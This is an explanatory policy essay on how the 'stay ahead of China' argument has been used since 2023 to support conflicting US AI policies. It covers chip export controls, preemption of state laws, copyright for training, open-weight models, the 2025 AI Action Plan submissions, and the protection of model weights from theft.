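# How the argument for staying ahead of China has been used for opposite AI policies since 2023

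## The claim that America must stay ahead of China, and how it supports a policy

The China-lead argument is that the United States must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI) and should therefore adopt a particular policy. Since 2023, American companies, investors, officials and safety advocates have used it to argue for policies that contradict each other. Some want the government to stop American firms from selling AI chips to China, while others want it to allow the sales. Some use the argument to oppose nearly any rule on AI developers, while Anthropic, itself a developer, has used it to support government safety testing.

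People used one Chinese model to argue for very different policies. In January 2025 the company DeepSeek released R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and let anyone download it. Quartz reported that DeepSeek said it had trained an earlier model for $5.6 million, on Nvidia chips weaker than those American firms use. Technology shares fell around the world, and President Trump told House Republicans that R1 should be a "wake-up call". David Sacks, the venture capitalist advising Trump on AI, wrote that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that limits on chip sales to China had become "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". In March,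 OpenAI (2025) told the White House that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted work and American ones could not.

All of them held these positions before R1 came out. Trump revoked Biden's order the day R1 was released, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the argument. Amodei says at the start of his essay that he had argued for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. The newsletter Platformer observed in *America crafts an AI action plan* that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before the company was well known.

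A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. R1 is an "open-weight" model because DeepSeek published its weights. Companies that keep their weights secret worry about theft, because a thief would get the trained model without paying for the training. Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, here mainly AI chips and the machines that make them. Federal preemption means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. It became an AI issue because state legislators write so many AI bills. OpenAI counted 781 by March 2025 and asked for relief from them.

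### The three steps

Written out, the argument runs like this, with X standing for any policy:

1. The lead over China matters, for military, economic or safety reasons.
2. X would lengthen the lead, or shorten it.
3. That effect outweighs X's other costs and benefits.

So the United States should adopt X, or reject it.

The camps that use the argument agree that America must stay ahead of China, but their reasons differ. Sacks said on Fox News, in remarks quoted by the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2025), that no American should accept a world where China could "reap the economic and military benefits" of winning. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, probably in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China had those chips too, he feared it would put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China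 did not have them, he thought the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, since AI systems can help build better AI systems.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on how the competition might look two years on, gives a safety reason for staying ahead. It argues that if Chinese labs were level or close behind, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore values a lead partly because it leaves room for caution, whereas Sacks thinks caution, at least in the form of government approvals, would cause the country to lose its lead.

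The second step is a claim about cause and effect, and the two camps disagree about it. At an event that Axios described in *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Amodei argued that American chips, even older ones, help Chinese companies improve their models. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, countered that selling the chips takes revenue from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and so slows their progress. Both men want America ahead, but they disagree about what Chinese companies would do with American chips and without them. Evidence could narrow that disagreement.

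R1 was weaker evidence on this step than the people citing it implied. A strong Chinese model is some evidence of how fast Chinese companies move, but not of whether Biden's order had slowed American ones, and Sacks's post gave no estimate of that. Sacks also assumed that China had put no similar restrictions on its own companies, but Fortune (2025), reporting the post, pointed out that China had recently adopted AI rules. A model's test scores also can't establish how a copyright ruling in an American court would affect the lead. Of these policies, R1 bore directly only on chip controls, which were meant to slow companies like DeepSeek, and even there people disagreed about what it showed. Within days of R1's release, a Brookings Institution commentary, *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), suggested that the controls might be speeding China up by pushing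 its engineers to get more out of limited computing power.

The third step is a judgment about trade-offs, so evidence alone cannot settle it. Someone might agree that a safety rule would shorten the country's lead by a month and still want the rule, if the accident it prevents is bad enough. Much of the disagreement between Sacks and Anthropic over regulation seems to be of this kind, and it came into the open in July 2026, in a near repeat of the R1 episode. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, which beat leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in blind tests of front-end coding at roughly 40% lower cost. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, as Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He was complaining about bans on new data centers and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier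 Anthropic, which had published a long paper in May on why the lead over China is vital, had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue.

Axios added that American regulators cannot directly control a Chinese lab's release of an open-weight model. This partly supports Sacks's argument, because an approval process in Washington would bind American companies but not Moonshot. It does not settle whether an American company should be free to release a model that fails its safety tests, which was the question Anthropic's proposal raised.

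### What "lead" means

People who agree that the lead matters often mean different things by it. The word most often means the gap in months between the best American and the best Chinese models. In January 2025, Sacks put it at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. Amodei, writing at about the same time, thought DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Sacks compared R1 with OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months before, while Amodei compared V3, the model underneath R1, with general-purpose American models such as Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In May 2026, a Commerce Department analysis put a newer Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

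Computing power gives a different picture. The Modern War Institute at West Point credits the United States with over four thousand data centers to China's roughly four hundred, and with about five times the spending by the largest operators. (A count of buildings is a crude measure, since it leaves out how many AI chips each one holds.)

The Trump White House has mostly used the lead to mean adoption, the share of the world that runs on American technology. "The metric is market share," Krishnan said at the Axios event. Sacks gave the figure of 80 percent twice in the summer of 2025. In MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*, it was a share of global compute, or computing power. In the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, it was a share of the AI market five years on. These are not quite the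 same target, and nobody has a good way to calculate either. Krishnan suggested counting the tokens, or fragments of text, that models process, which is hard to do, especially for Chinese systems.

A fourth meaning is military use. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, said that once models are "good enough," the advantage goes to whoever puts them to work faster. On that view, a three-month lead can vanish quickly if the other side is better at fitting models into its operations.

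One of these leads can grow while another shrinks. Every American chip sold abroad adds to America's market share, but if the buyer is a Chinese lab, the sale may also narrow the gap between the best models. An American company that publishes its model's weights spreads American technology but also gives the model to its rivals. So two officials can both promise to protect "the lead" while supporting policies that undo each other. Anthropic includes several kinds of lead by naming four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and a country's political resilience through the economic changes AI brings. It ranks intelligence first but acknowledges that China could overcome weaker models by adopting them faster. *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, a survey by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), concludes that the answer depends on what you measure,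 with capability and capital favoring the United States, and cost and industrial capacity favoring China.

### From 2017 to ChatGPT

American worry about losing to China in AI dates largely from July 2017, when China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), called AI a new focus of international competition. It aimed for China to be in step with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Americans quoted the 2030 goal for years afterwards, but less often quoted the plan's admission that China lagged behind developed countries in areas including high-end chips.

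Technology companies soon used this worry to argue against tighter regulation. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, and Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help. According to CNN's transcript (2018), Zuckerberg accepted that companies should get special consent for sensitive features like face recognition, but said American companies must still be able to innovate there, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A photograph of his notes for the hearing showed a similar line, prepared in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook. *US-China AI Race* (2023), by the research group AI Now, collects these and later examples. In 2021, for instance, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that a set of antitrust bills would threaten national security.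 The Biden administration rejected that reasoning the same year, in an order that called for more competition at home to counter foreign monopolies. Beijing, meanwhile, was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own technology giants, Alibaba and Tencent.

Also in 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, delivered its final report. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commission wanted more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. It also thought the concentration of the AI industry in a few big firms threatened American competitiveness, nearly the opposite of what those firms were telling Congress about China.

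In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. According to Transformer, this was partly because of a belief among officials that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work) would gain irreversible dominance. So before ChatGPT's public release, people were already using the argument both to oppose restrictions on American companies and to support restrictions on trade with China.

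OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and within months Congress was talking about regulating AI. China was part of the debate from the start. Announcing plans for legislation, Senator Chuck Schumer said "We don't want to let China get ahead of us" while also asking for safety and protection. Schmidt had already said that "China is not busy stopping things" because of regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen made the strongest claim, writing in an essay against AI safety rules that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

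*Regulate or Compete?*, from the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, was one of the more careful replies of that year. It considered whether AI's risks justified regulation and how much the rules would slow innovation, and then whether America's lead was big enough to absorb the loss. It concluded that the risks and the lead were both large enough to justify guardrails, even if they stifled some innovation. Its point that China restrains its own companies has held up well. It cited rules on recommendation algorithms, a draft that would make developers liable for what their chatbots produce, and a 2021 crackdown that wiped a trillion dollars off Chinese technology firms. Its prediction that chip controls would "all but guarantee" that China lacked the semiconductors for the next generation of AI systems has not held up well, since DeepSeek released R1 less than two years later. The third step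 of the argument is easy for supporters of regulation to answer if America leads by years, because the country can lose a little of that lead and stay ahead. If the lead is only months, supporters of any policy have to justify whatever part of it they would give up, which is a large part of why R1 gave every side new material.

The camps in the chapters ahead overlap, and Sacks and Anthropic each belong to more than one:

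- Advocates of chip controls, among them Anthropic and many officials of the Biden years, who want to deny China advanced chips and keep American model weights from theft.
- Exporters, including Nvidia, Sacks and Krishnan, who want as much of the world as possible to build on American technology.
- Opponents of regulation, such as Sacks and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who say that state laws or federal approvals would let China pull ahead.
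- Developers, OpenAI above all, who want a clear right to train on copyrighted work.
- Safety advocates who want a long lead so that American developers can afford to slow down when it counts.
- Critics of the race framing, AI Now among them, who think the story serves the companies telling it and gets China wrong.

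## What companies asked for in the 2025 AI Action Plan consultation

President Trump's executive order of January 23, 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an AI Action Plan. On February 6 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the plan should contain, and it accepted comments until March 15. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page that hosts them, lists 10,068 responses.

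The government asked how to strengthen American dominance in AI, so anyone who wanted something from it had good reason to say their proposal would serve that goal, whatever they privately thought about China. The government also asked how to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies, which invited complaints about regulation. The submissions are therefore good evidence of what each organization wanted, but weaker evidence of how much it worried about China.

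### OpenAI's list of Chinese advantages

OpenAI tied more of its demands to China than any other big developer did. In its filing of March 13, Christopher Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, listed four strategic advantages that China enjoys:

- As an authoritarian state, it can quickly gather data, energy, engineers and the huge sums needed to build its own chip industry.
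- Through the Belt and Road Initiative, its program of infrastructure projects abroad, it can coerce countries that need the money into adopting Chinese AI.
- It gains from "regulatory arbitrage", because American states are writing AI laws that are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.
- It gains from "copyright arbitrage", because Chinese developers are unlikely to respect other countries' copyright and probably have all the same data already, while no American statute clearly protects training.

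Arbitrage normally means profiting from a difference between two markets, but here the difference is between two sets of laws. The second half of the list is therefore about American and European law. Each item matches a demand later in the filing. The item on China's resources corresponds to public support for American data centers and power, Belt and Road to wider exports, and the two kinds of arbitrage to relief from state laws and freedom to train on copyrighted work. OpenAI's fifth demand, faster government adoption of AI, has a Chinese counterpart in Beijing's targets for using AI in its administration and military.

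Lehane rated DeepSeek's R1 as at best on par with several American models, but he took it as a sign that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He seems to have used "lead" to mean the gap between the two countries' best models, though he gave no figure in months.

### State laws and model testing

OpenAI proposed that AI companies work voluntarily with the Commerce Department, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, the department's model-testing body. The administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the proposal, the government could test American models on secure premises, compare them with foreign models, and check the foreign models for back doors. In return, the companies would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to federal contracts, and protection from state rules on the security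 of frontier models. OpenAI's only example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. The company acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

The enforcement point has some merit, but whether it helps China depends on how much the state laws would slow American developers, which Lehane did not estimate. The government would also have gained little from the bargain. Meyer (2025) compared the filings for Fortune in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* and noted that most of the top AI companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this kind of testing under Biden.

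Anthropic (2025), which filed a week before OpenAI, did not mention federal preemption. It mentioned state governments only as partners in speeding up permits for power plants and data centers. It asked the administration to expand testing by keeping the AI Safety Institute, having federal scientists and security agencies develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and giving the testers classified computing facilities and specialist staff. It also went beyond OpenAI's voluntary scheme by saying that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them.

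Anthropic also cited R1. Its early tests had found that the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious, though Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be dangerous. These results are decent evidence that Washington should be able to examine foreign models quickly, but they are less relevant to what American developers should have to do. Anthropic had better evidence on that question from its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model, released the month before, had shown what the company called concerning improvements in helping with parts of biological weapons work.

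Platformer described the filing as a safety agenda in national-security language and compared it to a pill hidden in peanut butter. The filing hardly uses the word "safety" except in the name of the AI Safety Institute. Avoiding the word was probably sensible, since Vice President Vance had told a Paris summit in February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

Google asked for much the same relief from state laws as OpenAI, but hardly mentioned China. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), the company asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models, arguing that a patchwork of rules would slow development. It accepted federal regulation of particular uses of AI, in proportion to their risk. It opposed holding developers responsible for what customers do with their models, and it wanted the government's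 technical evaluations to stay voluntary. Google wrote of a "global AI competition", but it named China only in a passage on patents. Chinese entities hold a growing share of American AI patents, and Google feared that foreign owners could use wrongly granted ones to block American companies.

Uber and JPMorgan Chase also asked for preemption, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Neither company competes with DeepSeek, so preemption evidently also appealed to companies for ordinary commercial reasons.

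Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, did cite competition with China. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) argued that the federal government should lead on regulating AI models while states police harmful conduct within their borders. They worried mainly about start-ups, some of which have no lawyer on staff and would struggle with compliance that a large company could absorb. That argument does not depend on China, but they added that the Chinese model R1 had shown how "failing to prioritize competitiveness may slow American AI development". It is hard to see which American rules had held anyone back, since Biden's executive order had put only light duties on model developers and SB 1047 had never become law.

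The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued for keeping the AI Safety Institute because states would otherwise write their own rules without any federal guidance, according to a passage reproduced by the law and policy site Just Security. On that view, cutting federal oversight would add to the patchwork of state laws that the companies were complaining about.

### Chip exports

The submitters disagreed most about the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January. It sorted countries into three tiers for exports of AI chips. As Meyer explained, fewer than 20 countries were in the top tier and could import American chips without caps. Most countries were in the second tier and faced limits meant partly to stop China from getting chips through other countries. China was in the third tier, along with other countries under American arms embargoes.

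OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but change which countries belonged in them. Countries that promised to use AI in ways that "promote more freedoms for their citizens" could join the top tier if chips were unlikely to leak from them. The second tier would shrink to countries with a record of letting chips leak to China. Borrowing from business planning, OpenAI defined the total market as the whole world except China and its few allies, and said the government should sign up as much of it as possible. In this part of the filing, OpenAI focused on leading in adoption, and wanted America to be "winning diffusion".

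OpenAI wanted to keep strict controls on China itself and suggested extending them to chips used for large-scale inference (running a trained model) and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting feedback. OpenAI did not name a chip, but Anthropic named the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within the existing limits. Anthropic said the H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at the first stage of training but excels at generating text. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of generated text because the model learns from its own attempts.

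Anthropic also wanted the Diffusion Rule tightened, while OpenAI wanted it loosened. The rule let buyers in second-tier countries order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, without a license, and these orders did not count toward any cap. Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this and asked for a lower threshold. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting a data center with more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with America's, act against chip smuggling to China and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

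Stealing models was the other way China could get around the controls, since a stolen model is the product of the computing power they were meant to deny it. Anthropic therefore asked for intelligence sharing between AI labs and spy agencies, faster security clearances, new federal security standards for the computers that train and run models, and export restrictions on some model weights. OpenAI was less keen on restricting weights. It wrote that controls on them, "if any", should leave room for spreading American models.

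Anthropic told the White House that existing chip controls had "effectively constrained" America's rivals. This claim needed more support than Anthropic gave it, because DeepSeek had released R1 less than seven weeks earlier. The controls may well have slowed DeepSeek without stopping it, but Anthropic did not estimate how much they had slowed it, and elsewhere in the filing it treated R1 as a warning.

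In a blog post that Meyer summarized, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company wanted more countries in the top tier, as OpenAI did. Microsoft also wanted more money spent on enforcing the requirement that the best chips go only to data centers the government has certified as secure, since Chinese companies could rent computing power from small providers in Asia and the Middle East that ask few questions. Google disliked the whole rule, which it said placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". The Center for Data Innovation doubted the policy itself, saying that controls hurt American firms "without meaningfully slowing China's progress".

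These positions match what each company sells. Google and Microsoft rent out computing power around the world, so caps on foreign countries lose them customers. Strict certification would also hurt Microsoft's smaller competitors. Anthropic sold neither chips nor data-center space. These interests don't make any company's position wrong, but they help explain why companies that all wanted to keep China behind disagreed about the same rule.

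### Copyrighted work and open models

Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. OpenAI argued that training a model qualifies, because the model learns patterns from existing works to make something new. It then called this a matter of national security, in the passage about the race being "effectively over".

That conclusion leaves out licenses, which American companies could still buy without fair use, as OpenAI had been doing. They would lose only cheap and quick access to data. Platformer called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if its companies had to pay. Google made the companies' case more carefully, again without mentioning China, writing that negotiating with data holders is often unpredictable and slow. That is a serious practical objection for a model trained on a large part of the public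 internet, but it falls well short of showing that the race would be over.

OpenAI's copyright requests were also modest given the emergency it described. It wanted the government to resist other countries' copyright rules, track how much data American companies could get, open up more government data, and weigh in on domestic lawsuits where principles were at stake. Meta went further and asked for an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use. A16z wanted the administration to clarify that existing law protects training. Anthropic didn't mention copyright or preemption, and its filing discussed intellectual property only as something AI companies own and need protected from theft.

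The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for more than 2,200 American publishers, used the comparison with China to defend copyright in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). It argued that strong copyright is part of what sets America apart from China, and that AI companies were citing Chinese infringement as a reason to do the same. The group counted over 100 publicly reported licensing deals between AI developers and rights holders, with OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the buyers. It asked the White House to leave copyright law unchanged, encourage licensing and have developers disclose which works they collect.

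The publishers' strongest point was that AI companies also rely on other people respecting their intellectual property. OpenAI had itself complained about DeepSeek, a Chinese company it suspected of violating OpenAI's terms of service through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The publishers were less convincing when they linked lax copyright to fragile economies, because they had no evidence that lax copyright had held back Chinese AI.

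Others made a simpler patriotic case for copyright. A newspaper editorial quoted by Columbia Journalism Review argued that protecting creators' rights is "precisely what distinguishes the United States from communist China". More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, signed a submission asking Trump not to weaken copyright.

Meta's filing was mostly about a different concern, that the government might restrict open-weight models like its own Llama. In a submission it gave to Platformer, Meta called these models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". It argued that if America put export controls on them, DeepSeek would set the standard on which the world builds. Meta had a point about adoption, though Chinese developers can use open models too. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention researchers who had used Llama to build applications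 for the Chinese military.

Like Meta, three organizations that don't sell AI models wanted America to stay at the frontier of open models, according to Just Security. They were the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two Washington think tanks that study technology and national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. They feared that developing countries would otherwise adopt Chinese models with authoritarian values built in. CNAS proposed that the United States quickly release modified versions of Chinese open models with the censorship removed.

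### Energy, procurement and the full comparison

Nearly every company that builds or runs AI wanted more electricity soon. Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027 and proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by that year. OpenAI complained that a transmission line can take ten years or more to complete. It suggested special economic zones with faster permits and possibly a national security waiver from environmental review. It also suggested federal priority orders for turbines and transformers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also asked for faster permits or a better grid.

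The developers agreed almost as widely that the government should buy and use more AI. OpenAI wrote that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers. Anthropic wanted agencies to identify every task in which employees handle text, images, audio or video, and add AI to each one. The Center for Democracy & Technology was a rare dissenter, warning that agencies that rushed would waste money on "snake oil".

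Companies unsurprisingly agree on wanting more power for their data centers and more government customers. A shortage of electricity for computing could plausibly slow American developers in their competition with China. Federal purchasing, however, does little to change the gap between the two countries' best models, and matters mainly if the lead is measured by how widely each country uses AI.

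In the comparison below, "(China)" marks a demand that the submitter justified at least partly by competition with China, and a dash means no recorded demand. The entries for Microsoft and Meta are based on Meyer, PYMNTS and Platformer, and those for CNAS and CSET on Just Security. The a16z entry on public computing comes from a follow-up post, Perault (2025), in *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure*.

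| Submitter | State AI laws | Chip exports | Training on copyrighted work | Federal testing of models | Open-weight models | Energy and federal use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shield companies that volunteer for testing (China) | Keep the tiers, widen the top one, bar China (China) | Fair use (China) | Voluntary | Support | Both (China) |
| Anthropic | — | Tighten, including the H20 (China) | — | Expand; require if evidence shows critical risks (China) | — | Both |
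| Google | Override for frontier models | Lighten the burden on cloud companies | Fair use | Voluntary | — | Both |
| Microsoft | — | Widen the top tier, enforce data-center security (China) | — | — | — | Both |
| Meta | Against fragmented state rules | — | Fair use by executive order | — | No export controls (China) | Federal use |
| a16z | Federal lead on models (China) | — | Clarify that the law protects training | Regulate harms, not model development | Support | Public computing for start-ups (China) |
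| News/Media Alliance | — | — | Licensing and disclosure (China) | — | — | — |
| CNAS | — | Agreements against smuggling (China) | — | Support, with AI labs | Support (China) | Both |
| CSET | — | — | — | Support, with AI labs | Support (China) | Federal use |

Google's row has no China mark, but its requests on state laws and copyright are close to OpenAI's. Companies could therefore ask for at least those two policies without arguing that the US must stay ahead of China.

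### What the July plan took up

The White House released America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The science adviser Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote it, according to Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, a newsletter by someone who worked on the plan. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) counted over 90 federal actions in it, under the headings of faster innovation, domestic infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad.

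The administration adopted most of what the companies had agreed on, including faster permits for data centers and power and fewer obstacles to federal purchasing. It also backed open models. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open source models* described this as a "more the merrier" approach to spreading AI on American terms, after Trump had looked likely to follow Biden in limiting American technology to contain China.

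On state laws, OpenAI, Google and a16z got something weaker than they wanted. The plan could not override those laws, for the reason in Lehane's footnote, and Congress had recently declined to pass a moratorium on them, so the administration used federal funding instead. *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, by thezvi, explained that the plan told the White House budget office to consider a state's regulatory climate when handing out AI-related funds, and that the administration may also use the Federal Communications Commission to put pressure on states. The plan went further with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. Insurance Journal's *Trump’s AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) reported that the commission was to review its Biden-era investigations, and even its final orders, for anything that unduly burdens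 AI innovation.

OpenAI had told the White House that the outcome of the AI race might depend on fair use. The plan was about winning that race, but it did not cover copyright.

Anthropic got much of what it had asked for on testing. The plan affirmed CAISI's work evaluating frontier models for national security problems and prioritized research on understanding and controlling AI systems. In its response the same day, Anthropic called the plan's emphasis on preparing for future risks "appropriate and excellent", but regretted that the plan did not do more to make leading developers publish how they test for catastrophic risks. Anthropic had said nothing about state laws in March. It now said it would prefer a single national standard, but it opposed stopping states from acting if the federal government failed to.

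Anthropic's main complaint was that the administration had just reversed its position and was going to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China. The plan, however, described denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". Anthropic quoted that sentence, strongly agreed with it, and asked the White House to keep the H20 controls.

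## Denying China chips and guarding model weights, or selling chips to China

Anthropic and others who want to deny China chips mostly measure America's lead by the gap between the two countries' best models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his allies in the White House measure it by market share. The July 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China therefore hurt America's lead by Anthropic's measure but helped it by Huang's.

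### Why deny China chips

The case for denying China chips starts with scaling laws, the finding that a model's results improve smoothly as developers put more into training it. Amodei illustrated this in January 2025 with a made-up example in which a model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. Much of that money goes on chips, so a country that can't get them can't train the better models.

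DeepSeek seemed to refute this by training a strong model cheaply. Amodei answered that training is always getting cheaper. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance about fourfold each year, and that companies spend the savings on smarter models instead of buying fewer chips. DeepSeek's V3 was somewhat worse than the best American models of the year before, so by his estimate a cost about an eighth of theirs would have been normal. If he is right, more efficient training is no reason to drop chip controls, because it lets a developer get more out of every chip it can buy.

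In October 2024, Amodei had explained what the lead was for in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about AI's benefits. He proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, he wrote, the adversaries might also see that they were better off taking the deal and giving up the contest. Amodei admitted that this would be very difficult and need "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to threaten and when to share.

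Denying China chips only works if China can't make enough good ones itself. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans, which found that Huawei would make 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on a chip, and it can't yet mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also argued that an advantage in computing power compounds, because a lab with more of it can run more experiments and find better methods. It thought the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened the controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models.

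Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a comment on the AI Diffusion Rule, predicted that countries limited to older chips could face training costs ten times higher by 2027. It also argued that DeepSeek's experience showed export controls were working, because DeepSeek called chip restrictions its main constraint and needed two to four times as much power to get similar results.

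That seems to conflict with what Amodei had written three months earlier, that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies. It reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, perhaps a third to a half of what a major American lab had. Both statements could be true if DeepSeek was using chips it had bought before the rules tightened and expected a shortage later. Amodei did expect the gap to grow with the next generation of data centers. But in that case R1 was poor evidence that the controls worked, because they had hardly begun to limit DeepSeek when it trained the model.

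Some people who badly want to keep China behind doubt that chips are the bottleneck. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays widely read in Washington and Silicon Valley. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost tens of thousands, largely because the coalition's weapons were a few decades newer.

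Aschenbrenner nevertheless thought China could get the chips. It could already make them with a 7-nanometer process, the one used for Nvidia's A100, and Huawei's best chip seemed only two to three times worse for the money. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centers, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as exists in the whole United States. But he said nobody knew how many chips China could make. If the production figures Anthropic cites are right, they count against his view, because decent chips are of limited use to a country that can make so few.

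### Guarding weights and research secrets

Because he thought China could build or buy enough computing power, Aschenbrenner worried more about theft. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series, he wrote that he most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. China could run many copies of it, automate its own research and catch up almost at once, even if it had been far behind. American developers would then have no time to spare for safety.

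He thought the labs should protect their research methods even sooner than their weights, because they were already inventing the methods for future systems. He estimated that these secrets could be worth as much as a data center 10 to 100 times larger. Chip controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold and cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars. These estimates are loose, but the comparison is reasonable. There is little point in making a rival pay three times as much for chips while letting it have methods that save it more than that.

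RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, made the more detailed case for starting with weights. A rival needs computing power, data and methods to rebuild a frontier model, but to use a stolen one it needs only the model's basic design and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas such as a model's design, which an engineer can memorize. Weights fill terabytes, so a security team has a fair chance of noticing someone copying them, and few employees need a full copy.

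RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for its study of how to protect model weights. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive helped write the study, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security against them. Level five is meant to stop the most capable governments even when the theft is their top priority. RAND later extended the scheme to research methods, the secrets Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect, and found them far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

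Tight security also slows research, which could shorten America's lead, but Aschenbrenner argued that the country would be better off keeping the results of research done at 90 percent speed than losing everything at full speed. A single company can't easily make that choice, because its American competitors would overtake it, so he wanted the government to be heavily involved. He assumed that without tight security China would get everything. If China would get only some of the secrets, and some of those late, a 10 percent slowdown is harder to justify, though it may still be worth it to protect the weights of the most dangerous models.

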